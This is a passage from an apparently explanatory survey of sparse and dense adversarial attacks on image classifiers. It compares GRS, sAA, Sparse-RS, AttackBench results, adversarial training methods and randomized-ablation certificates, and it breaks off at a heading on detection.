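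The sign of the gradient is also somewhat informative about colour. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the extreme colour it indicated was the best of the eight in 26–36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. On ImageNet, it was the best in 15–23% of cases.

GRS uses the gradient in proportion to this reliability. After starting from k random pixels, it repeats these steps:

1. Score each pixel outside the set by the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from adding it, and each pixel in the set by its predicted contribution.
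2. Draw some pixels to add, with a mild preference for high scores, and the same number to remove, with a stronger preference for low contributions.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the gradient's signs.
4. Run the network forwards and backwards on the new image. Keep the image if the margin has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. After a rejection, exclude the pixels just tried until the search next accepts a swap.

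For example, suppose a pixel has colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the margin's gradient there is (−1, 0.4, 0.5). Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.8, and lowering green and blue to 0 should lower it by 0.2 and 0.45. The pixel's score is the total, 1.45, and its colour becomes (1, 0, 0) if the search adds it.

A temperature T controls the strength of the preference. A pixel whose score is z standard deviations above the average is exp(z/T) times as likely as an average pixel to enter a proposal. GRS uses T = 4 for adding pixels and T = 1 for removing them. Some ImageNet pixels have extremely high scores. A pixel with z = 10 would be about 12 times as likely to enter a proposal at T = 4, but 22,000 times as likely at T = 1. With T = 1 for adding, the search would repeatedly pick a few pixels whose predictions are among the worst. In tests on two ImageNet networks, the attack failed on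 13.0% and 11.0% of images with that setting, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at T = 4.

### Which parts of GRS matter

The acceptance rule makes the largest difference. Changing GRS to accept every proposal left 9.1–29.2 percentage points more images unbroken across ten combinations of network and budget. The other choices matter less. In an earlier version of the attack on CIFAR-10, replacing the gradient-based colours with random ones left 0.9–2.5 points more images unbroken, choosing the pixels uniformly at random left 0.5–1.3 more, and removing the gradient altogether left 1.3–5.9 more. Within this design, then, checking each change against the real loss helps more than guidance from the gradient. Sparse-PGD might not gain the same amount from such a check, since its proposals are quite different.

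GRS uses three forward passes per step, or 30,000 for a full run, compared with up to 70,000 for sAA. Across 18 main combinations of network and budget, it was stronger than sAA or within one point of it on 17, and statistically significantly stronger on eight. These figures come from the attack's own designers, though they chose its settings on separate images, which guards against tuning to the test. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, sAA broke significantly more images. GRS also needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS in the black-box setting.

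GRS matched Sparse-RS on one of the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD and beat it by 3.4 points on the other, where both the gradient-based proposals and the gradient-based colours contributed. This remains unexplained, because the single-pixel measurements suggest that the gradient should be useless or worse on these networks, and gradient-based proposals are accepted no more often than random ones. The measurements must therefore leave out something about how a sequence of swaps works.

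## Which attacks are strongest, and which are fastest?

FGSM is the fastest of these attacks because it needs only one gradient. Which attack is strongest depends on the norm, the network and the budget. The table lists the computation per image for a typical run, counting a forward pass through the network as 1 and a backward pass as 2.

| Attack | Norm | Problem | Gradients | Typical run | Cost |
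|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | Yes | 1 step | 3 |
| BIM | ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | Yes | 10 steps | 30 |
| PGD | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Fixed budget | Yes | 20 steps | 60 |
| APGD | ℓ∞, ℓ2 | Fixed budget | Yes | 100 steps | 300 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm | Yes | 3 steps, ten classes | About 63 |
| DDN | ℓ2 | Minimum norm | Yes | 100 steps | 300 |
| FMN | All four | Minimum norm | Yes | 1,000 steps | 3,000 |
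| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | ℓ2 | Minimum norm | Yes | 20 rounds of 1,000 steps | 60,000 |
| JSMA | ℓ0 | Minimum norm with a cap | Yes | Up to 56 steps on MNIST | Up to 280 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | ℓ0 | Minimum norm | Yes | One ℓ2 attack per removed pixel | Varies |
| SparseFool | ℓ0, through ℓ1 | Minimum norm | Yes | Several rounds of DeepFool | About 66 per round |
| PGD0 | ℓ0 | Fixed budget | Yes | 20 steps, 10 restarts | 600 |
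| σ-zero | ℓ0 | Minimum norm | Yes | 1,000 steps | 3,000 |
| Sparse-RS | ℓ0 | Fixed budget | No | 10,000 queries | 10,000 |
| Sparse-PGD | ℓ0 | Fixed budget | Yes | 10,000 steps | 30,000 |
| GRS | ℓ0 | Fixed budget | Yes | 10,000 steps | 30,000 |
| sAA | ℓ0 | Fixed budget | In two of three attacks | Up to 10,000 steps per attack | Up to 70,000 |

Most gradient attacks use one forward and one backward pass per step. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes. A DeepFool step that compares ten classes needs one forward pass and ten backward passes, equivalent to 21 forward passes. A JSMA step can use one forward pass and just two backward passes, equivalent to 5 forward passes.

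By this count, sAA can take more than 1,000 times as much computation as 20-step PGD. Part of that gap comes from the chosen settings. PGD could also run for 10,000 steps, but it would usually gain little. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of PGD came within about two percentage points of AutoAttack's result. Sparse attacks can keep improving for much longer. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, extending an earlier version of GRS from 10,000 to 23,000 steps lowered one network's robust accuracy from 58.0% to 55.3%.

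### Why passes don't predict seconds

Two attacks with the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, BIM from the Foolbox library took 692 seconds and PGD from AdvLib took 282, although each made about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. The difference is probably due to batching, which lets a graphics processor work on many images at once. The tests searched for a separate ε for each image, and only AdvLib allowed different ε values within a batch. When the researchers ran the attacks on one image at a time, they took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds.

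One implementation of an attack can make more passes through the network than another and still run faster. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, the original DeepFool code made 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while Foolbox's version made 81 and 80. If each backward pass counts as two forward passes, the totals are 52 and 241. The two versions found equally good perturbations, but the original took 32.9 seconds and Foolbox's took 21.2.

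An attack that stops at its first success takes longer on a robust network, because it needs few iterations on easy images but runs to its limit on resistant ones. In a batch, stopping early saves time only if the program removes the finished images. Counting passes through the network also leaves out other computation, such as JSMA's search through pairs of pixels.

### What a fair comparison requires

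A fair comparison uses the same norm, the same network, and either the same perturbation budget or the same success rate. It also includes how much computation each attack used.

An attack's average number of changed values can mislead without its success rate. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack changed one value on average and SparseFool changed 76. But the one-pixel attack succeeded on only 35.2% of images, compared with 100% for SparseFool, so its average covers only the easiest images.

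Which attack is stronger can depend on the budget k, even on a single network. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, an ImageNet ResNet-50 with standard training classified 20.0% of images correctly under Sparse-RS at k = 20, and 23.9% under the better version of Sparse-PGD. At k = 50 the order reversed, and accuracy was 5.3% under Sparse-RS and 3.7% under Sparse-PGD.

Carlini and Wagner's 2016 comparison met some of these conditions. They kept the norms separate, testing their ℓ0 attack against JSMA, their ℓ2 attack against DeepFool, and their ℓ∞ attack against FGSM and BIM. Their ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks found perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller than the earlier attacks did. Their ℓ∞ attack found perturbations similar in size to the best earlier ones but succeeded more often. FGSM often failed to reach a chosen target class at any ε. DeepFool can't aim for a chosen class, so they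 compared it with their ℓ2 attack's results for the easiest target class.

But they did not give the attacks equal computation. Their ℓ2 attack used thousands of gradients per image, while DeepFool used only a few dozen. The comparison showed that much smaller perturbations existed, which was what mattered for testing defences, but it did not show which attack used each gradient better.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

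AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, gives every attack the same limit on computation. It tests 102 implementations, taken from six code libraries and the attacks' original code. Each attack may make 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. A wrapper around the network counts the passes and saves the smallest successful perturbation. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without making further progress or needing changes to its code.

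AttackBench ranks attacks by the size of their perturbations, so for a fixed-budget attack it searches for the smallest ε that succeeds. It runs the attack at a starting ε, then doubles ε after each failure and halves it after each success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds. It then searches between them. All these trials count towards the 2,000 passes.

The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved on each image. Let dᵢ be the attack's distance for image i and dᵢ* the smallest distance found by any attack. If ε₀ is the largest of the dᵢ*, the score for one network comes to

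Σᵢ max(0, ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σᵢ (ε₀ − dᵢ*),

where the sums cover the images that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Suppose the best distances for three images are 1, 2 and 4, so ε₀ is 4 and the lower sum is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. An attack with distances of 2, 3 and 5 has an upper sum of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so its optimality is 60%.

One very resistant image can raise every score. If the example had a fourth image with a best distance of 100, and the attack needed 101, ε₀ would be 100 and the attack's optimality would be 290/293, or 99%, even though its perturbations for the other images would be unchanged. Two attacks whose scores differ by only a few points can therefore differ more on typical images.

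The table gives average optimality over five CIFAR-10 networks, with costs converted to the scale used above.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | APGD | 97.5% | 2,285 |
| ℓ∞ | BIM | 94.6% | 2,977 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9% | 80 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 46.8% | 385 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | 2,994 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9% | 2,285 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | 766 |
| ℓ2 | FGSM, ℓ2 version | 37.9% | 81 |
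| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 2,997 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 85.3% | 3,000 |
| ℓ0 | VFGA | 80.2% | 424 |
| ℓ0 | PGD0 | 66.7% | 2,721 |

We can't use these scores to compare dense attacks with sparse ones, because each score is relative to the best attack in the same norm. For example, PGD0's 66.7% doesn't mean it is stronger than FGSM.

BIM came within three points of APGD in ℓ∞, so a simple attack does well when it has enough steps and a search over ε. That search raises FGSM's compute figure from 3 to 80 because the libraries recompute the gradient for each ε, although one gradient would be enough.

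The per-image search removes the disadvantage FGSM had in the 2015 DeepFool comparison, which used a single ε for each network. FGSM now has a higher average score than DeepFool in ℓ∞, although the average depends heavily on a few networks. On one of these, the defence by Xiao and colleagues, DeepFool scored 0.9% and FGSM 51.8%. FAB had also failed on this defence in the AutoAttack tests. In ℓ2, DeepFool beat FGSM on the other four networks, by 67.2% to 45.5% on the one with standard training. DeepFool is therefore usually better than FGSM in ℓ2, but it can fail almost completely on a network with gradient masking.

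VFGA, a sparse attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, takes about a seventh as long as σ-zero. But on ImageNet it failed on more than a third of the images, even with no limit on perturbation size, while σ-zero succeeded on every image and scored 99.8%. PGD0 also did worse on ImageNet, scoring 39.2%. Cinà and colleagues list JSMA and SparseFool among the attacks in their benchmark but give no results for them.

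The library also affects the scores of attacks other than APGD. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack scored 96.0% in AdvLib, 84.8% in ART and 65.3% in TorchAttacks. The best of these versions came close to the top score with about a twentieth of the computation in the opening table, which suggests that the usual settings use more computation than needed on an undefended network. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of ℓ∞ APGD scored 97.0%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The researchers noted that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original runs used cross-entropy. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, including versions of DeepFool and FMN.

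Nearly all the highest-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so the size of a step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. No attack that ranks first in its norm uses a constant step size. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common among the highest-ranked attacks.

The AttackBench team includes designers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN, which rank at or near the top of the benchmark. The team published its code and used the default settings for nearly all the attacks, which makes the results easier to check. The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks, so it leaves out Sparse-RS.

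### Sparse attacks with a fixed number of pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares GRS with sAA's component attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 configurations (12 networks, one tested at two budgets) and five ImageNet networks. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps or queries. The table gives robust accuracy for some of these networks, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column counts an image as robust only if both sAA and GRS failed on it.

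| Network | k | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | sAA and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Wang) | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

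Sparse-RS beats Sparse-PGD on Wang's network but clearly loses to it on Sehwag's, so a ranking based on only one of these networks would be wrong for the other.

GRS needs less than half the computation of a full run of sAA. It was at most a point weaker than sAA on 17 of the 18 main settings, and 1.7 points weaker on the other, Sehwag's network. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that sAA missed, but missed 263 that sAA broke. On XCiT, running both attacks lowered robust accuracy by three points more than running GRS alone.

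GRS had a larger lead over sAA when the two used nearly equal computation. An earlier version of GRS, which ran for 23,000 steps and used 69,000 units of computation, was significantly stronger than sAA on eight of the 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and significantly weaker on one. Two separate runs of 10,000 steps used only 60,000 units in total and did better than the single long run on nine of the 13, so some of the extra computation is better used on a second run.

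These results come from a new preprint by the attack's own designers. The full version of GRS was run with only one random seed on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at k = 50, the standard deviations across three seeds were 0.2 to 0.5 points, as large as some of the differences from sAA.

The researchers also timed the attacks on one graphics card. The table gives seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-RS | GRS |
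|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 117 | 292 | 138 |
| ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | 20 | 172 | 277 | 166 |
| ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | 20 | 138 | 423 | 139 |

Sparse-RS needs a third as much computation per step as Sparse-PGD but took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long, so its official code must be slow for some other reason. GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as all three parts of sAA together, assuming that each part runs on every image. However, sAA passes on only the images that the previous attack failed to break. On Sehwag's network, the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD leaves 5.8% of images for the next attack, so sAA's real disadvantage is probably much smaller, although the remaining images take the longest because no early success stops the attack.

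σ-zero did much worse here than in AttackBench. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, it left 19–37% of images correctly classified at k = 20, compared with 3–12% for GRS. One reason is that σ-zero counts changed values, while this test counts pixels. AttackBench also did not include Sparse-PGD or Sparse-RS, so σ-zero faced weaker competition. On two of the ImageNet networks, GRS and σ-zero were about equally strong.

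### How few values does an attack need?

Lin and colleagues instead measured how many values each attack changes on average when it fools the network on every image. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 for ImageNet, and timed most of the attacks on VGG-16.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 values | ImageNet values | Seconds on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' attack | 44 | 57 | 4.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 52 | 424 | 20.8 |
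| SparseFool | 76 | 234 | – |
| FMN | 106 | 632 | – |
| Sparse-RS | 167 | 758 | 69.0 |

The average of 167 changed values for Sparse-RS is hard to reconcile with the GRS study. In that study, Sparse-RS broke all but 0.1% of the images on a similar CIFAR-10 network with standard training by changing 10 pixels, or at most 30 values. The average here is more than five times that limit. The cause may be that Sparse-RS needs k in advance. A single k large enough for the hardest image would inflate the average, like the single ε in the 2015 test of FGSM. Whatever the cause, the table probably understates how sparse Sparse-RS perturbations can be.

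The Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack does better than its age would suggest, ranking second on CIFAR-10 and taking less than a third as long as Sparse-RS on VGG-16. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, however, it changed 5,132 values on average, compared with 136 for the attack by Lin and colleagues. Their attack starts from a BIM perturbation, which may help when the target class is difficult to reach.

### Which norm gives the sparsest perturbations?

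Counting changed values treats a change of 0.001 like a change of 1. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓ_p Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, therefore used two measures that take the size of each change into account. One is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The other is the Hoyer measure,

(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1),

where N is the number of values. It is 0 when all the changes are equally large and 1 when only one value changes. For the three smallest perturbations in the four-input example, it gives 0 for ℓ∞, 0.29 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1. For (0.5, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) it gives 0.99, although all four values change.

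The experiments used nine network architectures and four image datasets, with p from 1 to 2. For each p, they used the ε that reduced a network's accuracy to a third of its normal value. This made all the attacks about equally successful, so the comparison was fair.

In a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation becomes steadily sparser as p falls towards 1. In these experiments, sparsity generally rose as p fell from 2, but both measures of sparsity had a local peak near p = 1.3, which was the highest point in the whole range for adversarially trained networks. The perturbations also became smoother as p increased, with neighbouring pixels changing by more similar amounts, but this levelled off at about p = 1.4. The researchers recommend p between 1.3 and 1.5 for attackers who want both sparsity and smoothness.

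The peak is weaker evidence about the norms than it appears, because the attack algorithm changed along with p. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for every larger value. At p = 1.01, where the norm is almost the same as ℓ1, Auto-Frank-Wolfe changed fewer pixels than ℓ1-APGD on most networks. The researchers think this difference between the algorithms is the main reason sparsity does not peak at p = 1. Their results still show that choosing ℓ1 does not guarantee the sparsest perturbation. With p close to 1, successful attacks on adversarially trained networks often had to change a large share of the image.

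### Do dense or sparse perturbations transfer better?

Lin and colleagues used VGG-19 to generate sparse perturbations and tested them on three other ImageNet networks. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each network.

| Attack | VGG-19 itself | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' attack | 99.9% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 | 96.2% | 84.6% | 55.6% | 47.5% |
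| Sparse-RS | 96.0% | 85.2% | 46.8% | 48.2% |
| FMN | 91.8% | 83.4% | 43.0% | 46.8% |

Sparse perturbations can transfer, especially between similar networks, but the transfer rates may partly reflect how easy the target networks are to fool. FMN perturbations built on ResNet-101 fooled that network on 60.1% of images and VGG-16 on 82.6%, even though an attack would normally do best on the network it was built for.

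The table includes no dense attack, so it doesn't show how sparse attacks compare with dense ones. Comparing its rates with Kurakin and colleagues' figures for FGSM and BIM would be misleading, because those figures came from two copies of Inception v3. Lin and colleagues show only one direct comparison, on the single image where their attack changed four values. Both their perturbation and BIM's were built on VGG-16. BIM's made VGG-19 predict "mink" with 98.6% confidence, and theirs did so with 97.9%. A perturbation from BruSLeAttack, another sparse attack, changed 425 values and did not fool VGG-19. Lin and colleagues' attack keeps part of BIM's perturbation, which may be why the two transferred so similarly.

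A larger test would also have to control for confidence, since Carlini and Wagner found that adversarial examples transferred better when the first network misclassified them more confidently. Minimum-norm attacks stop close to the first network's decision boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its budget and steps allow. So if PGD transferred better than σ-zero, the cause could be this extra confidence rather than the number of pixels changed.

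## Does resistance to dense attacks protect against sparse ones?

Resistance to dense attacks gives some protection against sparse ones, but the protection fades quickly as the attacker changes more pixels. CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks still classify about a quarter of images correctly when an attacker can change 10 pixels, but only about 6% at 20 pixels. A linear example shows why robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in another.

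### Equal dense robustness, unequal sparse robustness

Three linear classifiers each have four inputs, all at 0.5, and f is 0.8 for each classifier. As before, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is f divided by the sum of the absolute weights, and the smallest change to a single input that reaches the boundary is f divided by the largest absolute weight.

| Weights | Sum | ℓ∞ distance | Largest | Smallest change to one input |
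|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2, 1, −1) | 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 |

All three classifiers would appear equally robust in an ℓ∞ test. But if an attacker can change only one input, fooling the classifier that relies on a single input takes a quarter of the change needed to fool the one with equal weights.

The range is much wider for a CIFAR-10 image. Suppose all 3,072 values are 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 8/255. If the weights are equal in size, a sparse attacker has to push 193 values to 0 or 1, which means changing at least 65 pixels. If only one weight is nonzero, changing the corresponding value is enough. Deep networks aren't linear, so only experiments can show how much training against dense attacks protects them from sparse ones.

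### How densely trained networks do under sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu ran sAA on ten public CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense or ℓ1 attacks, and on networks they had trained themselves. The table gives robust accuracy when the attack can change k = 10 or k = 20 of the 1,024 pixels. For the last three rows, they trained separate networks for each k.

| Training | Target budget | Clean accuracy | k = 10 | k = 20 |
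|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ (four networks) | 8/255 | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| ℓ2 (four networks) | 0.5 | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| ℓ1 (two networks) | 12 | 76.2–80.7% | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD0 (two methods) | k pixels | 77.5–90.6% | 13.9–15.1% | 2.4–4.5% |
| sAT | k pixels | 84.5–86.4% | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | k pixels | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

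The four ℓ∞ networks differ by almost eight points in clean accuracy but by less than two and a half points in sparse robustness, so the more accurate ones are no harder to fool by changing a few pixels.

Two pairs of networks allow a closer comparison of ℓ∞ with ℓ2, because each pair shares an architecture and training method. At k = 10, the ℓ2 network did better in both pairs (43.1% versus 22.6%, and 30.6% versus 25.0%). At k = 20, it did better in one pair (10.2% versus 5.9%) and worse in the other (4.9% versus 6.7%).

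Of the ten networks, the ℓ1 networks are the most robust to sparse attacks at k = 20. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because the ℓ1 norm is the closest convex substitute for ℓ0, and ℓ1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse perturbations. But these networks are 13 to 18 points less accurate on clean images than the standard network.

A weak sparse attack would have missed most of this vulnerability. At k = 20, one ℓ∞ network kept 52.6% accuracy under SparseFool, whose perturbations were trimmed to fit the budget, but 5.3% under sAA.

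### Training on sparse perturbations

sAT is adversarial training with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD as the attack. sTRADES uses the same attack, but its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images. Both work best when the training attack may change more pixels than the test attack. In Zhong and Liu's experiments, the best ratio was six to one, or 120 pixels in training for a test at k = 20.

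Robustness depends heavily on which attack is used in training. One network trained on PGD0 perturbations kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 at k = 20 but only 4.5% under sAA. Like a network trained with FGSM, it resisted little other than the attack it was trained on.

On CIFAR-10, sTRADES reduced clean accuracy by about four points and sAT by about nine, compared with a standard network of nearly the same design. But on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, sAT scored 86.2% on clean images and the standard network 83.0%, though the test used only 500 images, so chance may explain part of the difference. On a traffic-sign dataset, sAT scored 99.8% and the standard network 99.9%.

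All these robust accuracies are upper limits, and Zhong and Liu's tests with square patches show that some are far too high. The sAT network for ImageNet-100 had 61.2% robust accuracy when sAA could change any 200 pixels. Accuracy fell to 10.0% when the attack had to put all its changes in two patches of 10 × 10 pixels. Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so the first test also allowed every perturbation in the patch test. The network's true robust accuracy at k = 200 is therefore at most 10.0%.

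The same happened on CIFAR-10, though less severely. Two 3 × 3 patches, or 18 pixels, reduced sTRADES's accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 61.7% for 20 pixels anywhere in the image. Both tests seem to use the same network, since the clean accuracy is 89.8% in each.

Zhong and Liu present the patch results as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. Training on patches of the right size raised accuracy under the patch attacks to 35.8% on ImageNet-100 and 72.3% on CIFAR-10. But the results also show a weakness in sAA, which probably misses these perturbations because it selects pixels one by one and so rarely forms a solid block.

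### Why one attack step is not enough

Adversarial training against sparse attacks is slow because it takes twenty attack steps per batch. When Zhong and colleagues used a single step of Sparse-PGD instead, robust accuracy at k = 20 fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

In ℓ∞ training, catastrophic overfitting happens because the single step has the wrong length, and a shorter step in the same direction may still fool the network. To test whether this also holds for sparse training, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations on a collapsed sAT network. Accuracy was 77.5% on clean images and stayed at or above 69.1% at every scale they tried, although sAA fooled the network on every image. At full size, the perturbations raised accuracy to 90.4%. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, which hardly overlapped with those that sAA found.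 This explains why GradAlign and ATTA, two remedies from ℓ∞ training, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

Zhong and colleagues also argue that the adversarial loss is less smooth in sparse training. A small update to the weights can move the worst perturbation to completely different pixels, so the gradient can jump at the next update. The jump can be larger when the old and new perturbations are farther apart. For the usual ℓ0 budget of 360 values, their ℓ2 distance can reach 26.8, compared with 6.9 for the ℓ1 budget of 24, 3.5 for ℓ∞ and 1.0 for ℓ2.

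Their measurements are consistent with this. Replacing a one-step perturbation with a many-step one changed the weight gradient by 15.8 on average under an ℓ0 budget of one pixel, and by less than 0.001 under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. However, each measurement used a different network, and the ℓ0 network was trained with one-step sAT, which tends to collapse. The rough loss could therefore be partly a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

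The proposed remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the loss in two ways. A trade-off loss combines the loss on clean images with the loss on perturbed ones, as sTRADES does. Soft labels, like those in defensive distillation, come from a running average of the network's earlier predictions. The method also adds random noise to the training images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at k = 20, always with one attack step.

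| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% |
| sAT with a trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| sAT with soft labels | 29.3% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% |
| sTRADES with soft labels | 61.4% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 trained in 50 minutes, compared with five and a half hours for 20-step sTRADES, and had slightly higher robust accuracy. But its clean accuracy was about seven points lower, at 82.5%. Adding soft labels and noise to 20-step sTRADES gave 65.5% robust accuracy and a similar loss of clean accuracy.

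The theory explains only part of this success. Zhong and colleagues prove that any soft label lowers their upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights. Yet label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability to the other classes, left robust accuracy at 0.0%. The labels that worked came from the network's own predictions, so they must help in some way the proof doesn't explain.

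### Do sparsely trained networks resist dense attacks?

A linear classifier that resists sparse attacks also has some resistance to dense ones, but not much. Suppose again that every value of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.5, and that no change to 20 pixels can alter the predicted class. The 20 pixels with the most weight hold at least 20/1,024 of the total weight, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary must be more than 0.5 × 20/1,024, or about 2.5/255. If all pixels have equal weight, the distance may be only slightly more than that, and an attack at 8/255 would then succeed.

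Even this modest guarantee may not hold for a deep network. Zhong and Liu compare sAT and sTRADES with other networks only on scattered pixels, rows and patches, so their results do not show how the two methods would perform at 8/255. The patch results are not encouraging, since training on scattered pixels gave limited protection even against other perturbations within the same pixel budget.

### Training against several norms

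A network can also train on dense and sparse perturbations together. For each image, the training program runs both attacks, then updates the weights using either the higher of the two losses or their average. Using the higher loss fits the goal better, because an image is robust to both attacks only if each one fails. Seven steps of PGD and 20 of Sparse-PGD would take 27 gradients per image.

For some data, no classifier can resist both dense and sparse attacks. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which is 1 for class A and 0 for class B, and 3,000 weak features, which are all 0.51 for class A and 0.49 for class B. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5, but an attacker can fool it by changing one value. A classifier that averages the weak features resists any change to 58 values, but an attacker can fool it by changing every weak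 feature by slightly more than 0.01.

Combining the features doesn't help if the attacker can choose between an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 and changing one value. Lowering every weak feature of a class A input by 0.02 gives a strong feature of 1 and weak features of 0.49. Changing the strong feature of a class B input from 0 to 1 gives the same input, so any classifier must get one of the two wrong. Real images are less clear-cut, but a milder form of this conflict could limit what training against several norms can achieve.

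### Certified defence by randomized ablation

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for an image.

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed a certified defence against ℓ0 attacks in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. According to *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), the defence keeps e randomly chosen pixels and replaces the others with a special value, such as the mean pixel value. A base classifier then labels the resulting image. The defence repeats this for many random choices of pixels and outputs the class with the most votes.

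The certificate follows from counting. An attacker who changes k of the d pixels can affect a vote only if it keeps at least one of those k pixels. The share of votes for which this happens is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e),

where C(n, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from n. The winning class can lose at most this share of the votes, so it still has a majority if it started with more than ½ + Δ.

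For a CIFAR-10 image with e = 25 and k = 25, Δ is about 0.465, so the winning class needs more than 96.5% of the votes. With e = 50, Δ rises to 0.72, and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports results matching this calculation. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the defence classifies correctly and can certify, here against any change to 25 pixels.

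| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.28% | 13.28% |
| 50 | 74.68% | 0% |
| 150 | 85.70% | 0% |

Keeping more pixels helps the base classifier but lets the attacker influence more of the votes. The defence has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the certificates hold at a set confidence level, 95% in this table.

The 13.28% is far below sTRADES's 61.7% at k = 20, but it is certified, so no attack within the budget can lower it if the certificates are valid. The 61.7% can still fall when a new attack is tried, as it apparently did with the patches.

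On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's median certificate covered 8 changed pixels, while the attacks they tried needed a median of 31 to fool the classifier. The true median lies between the two, because a certificate gives a lower limit on the number of pixels an attacker must change and a successful attack gives an upper limit. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) points out that a median captures only a small part of the full curve of certified accuracy against budget.

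These certificates offer no protection against dense attacks. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly affects every vote, so Δ is 1.

### Detecting the attack instead

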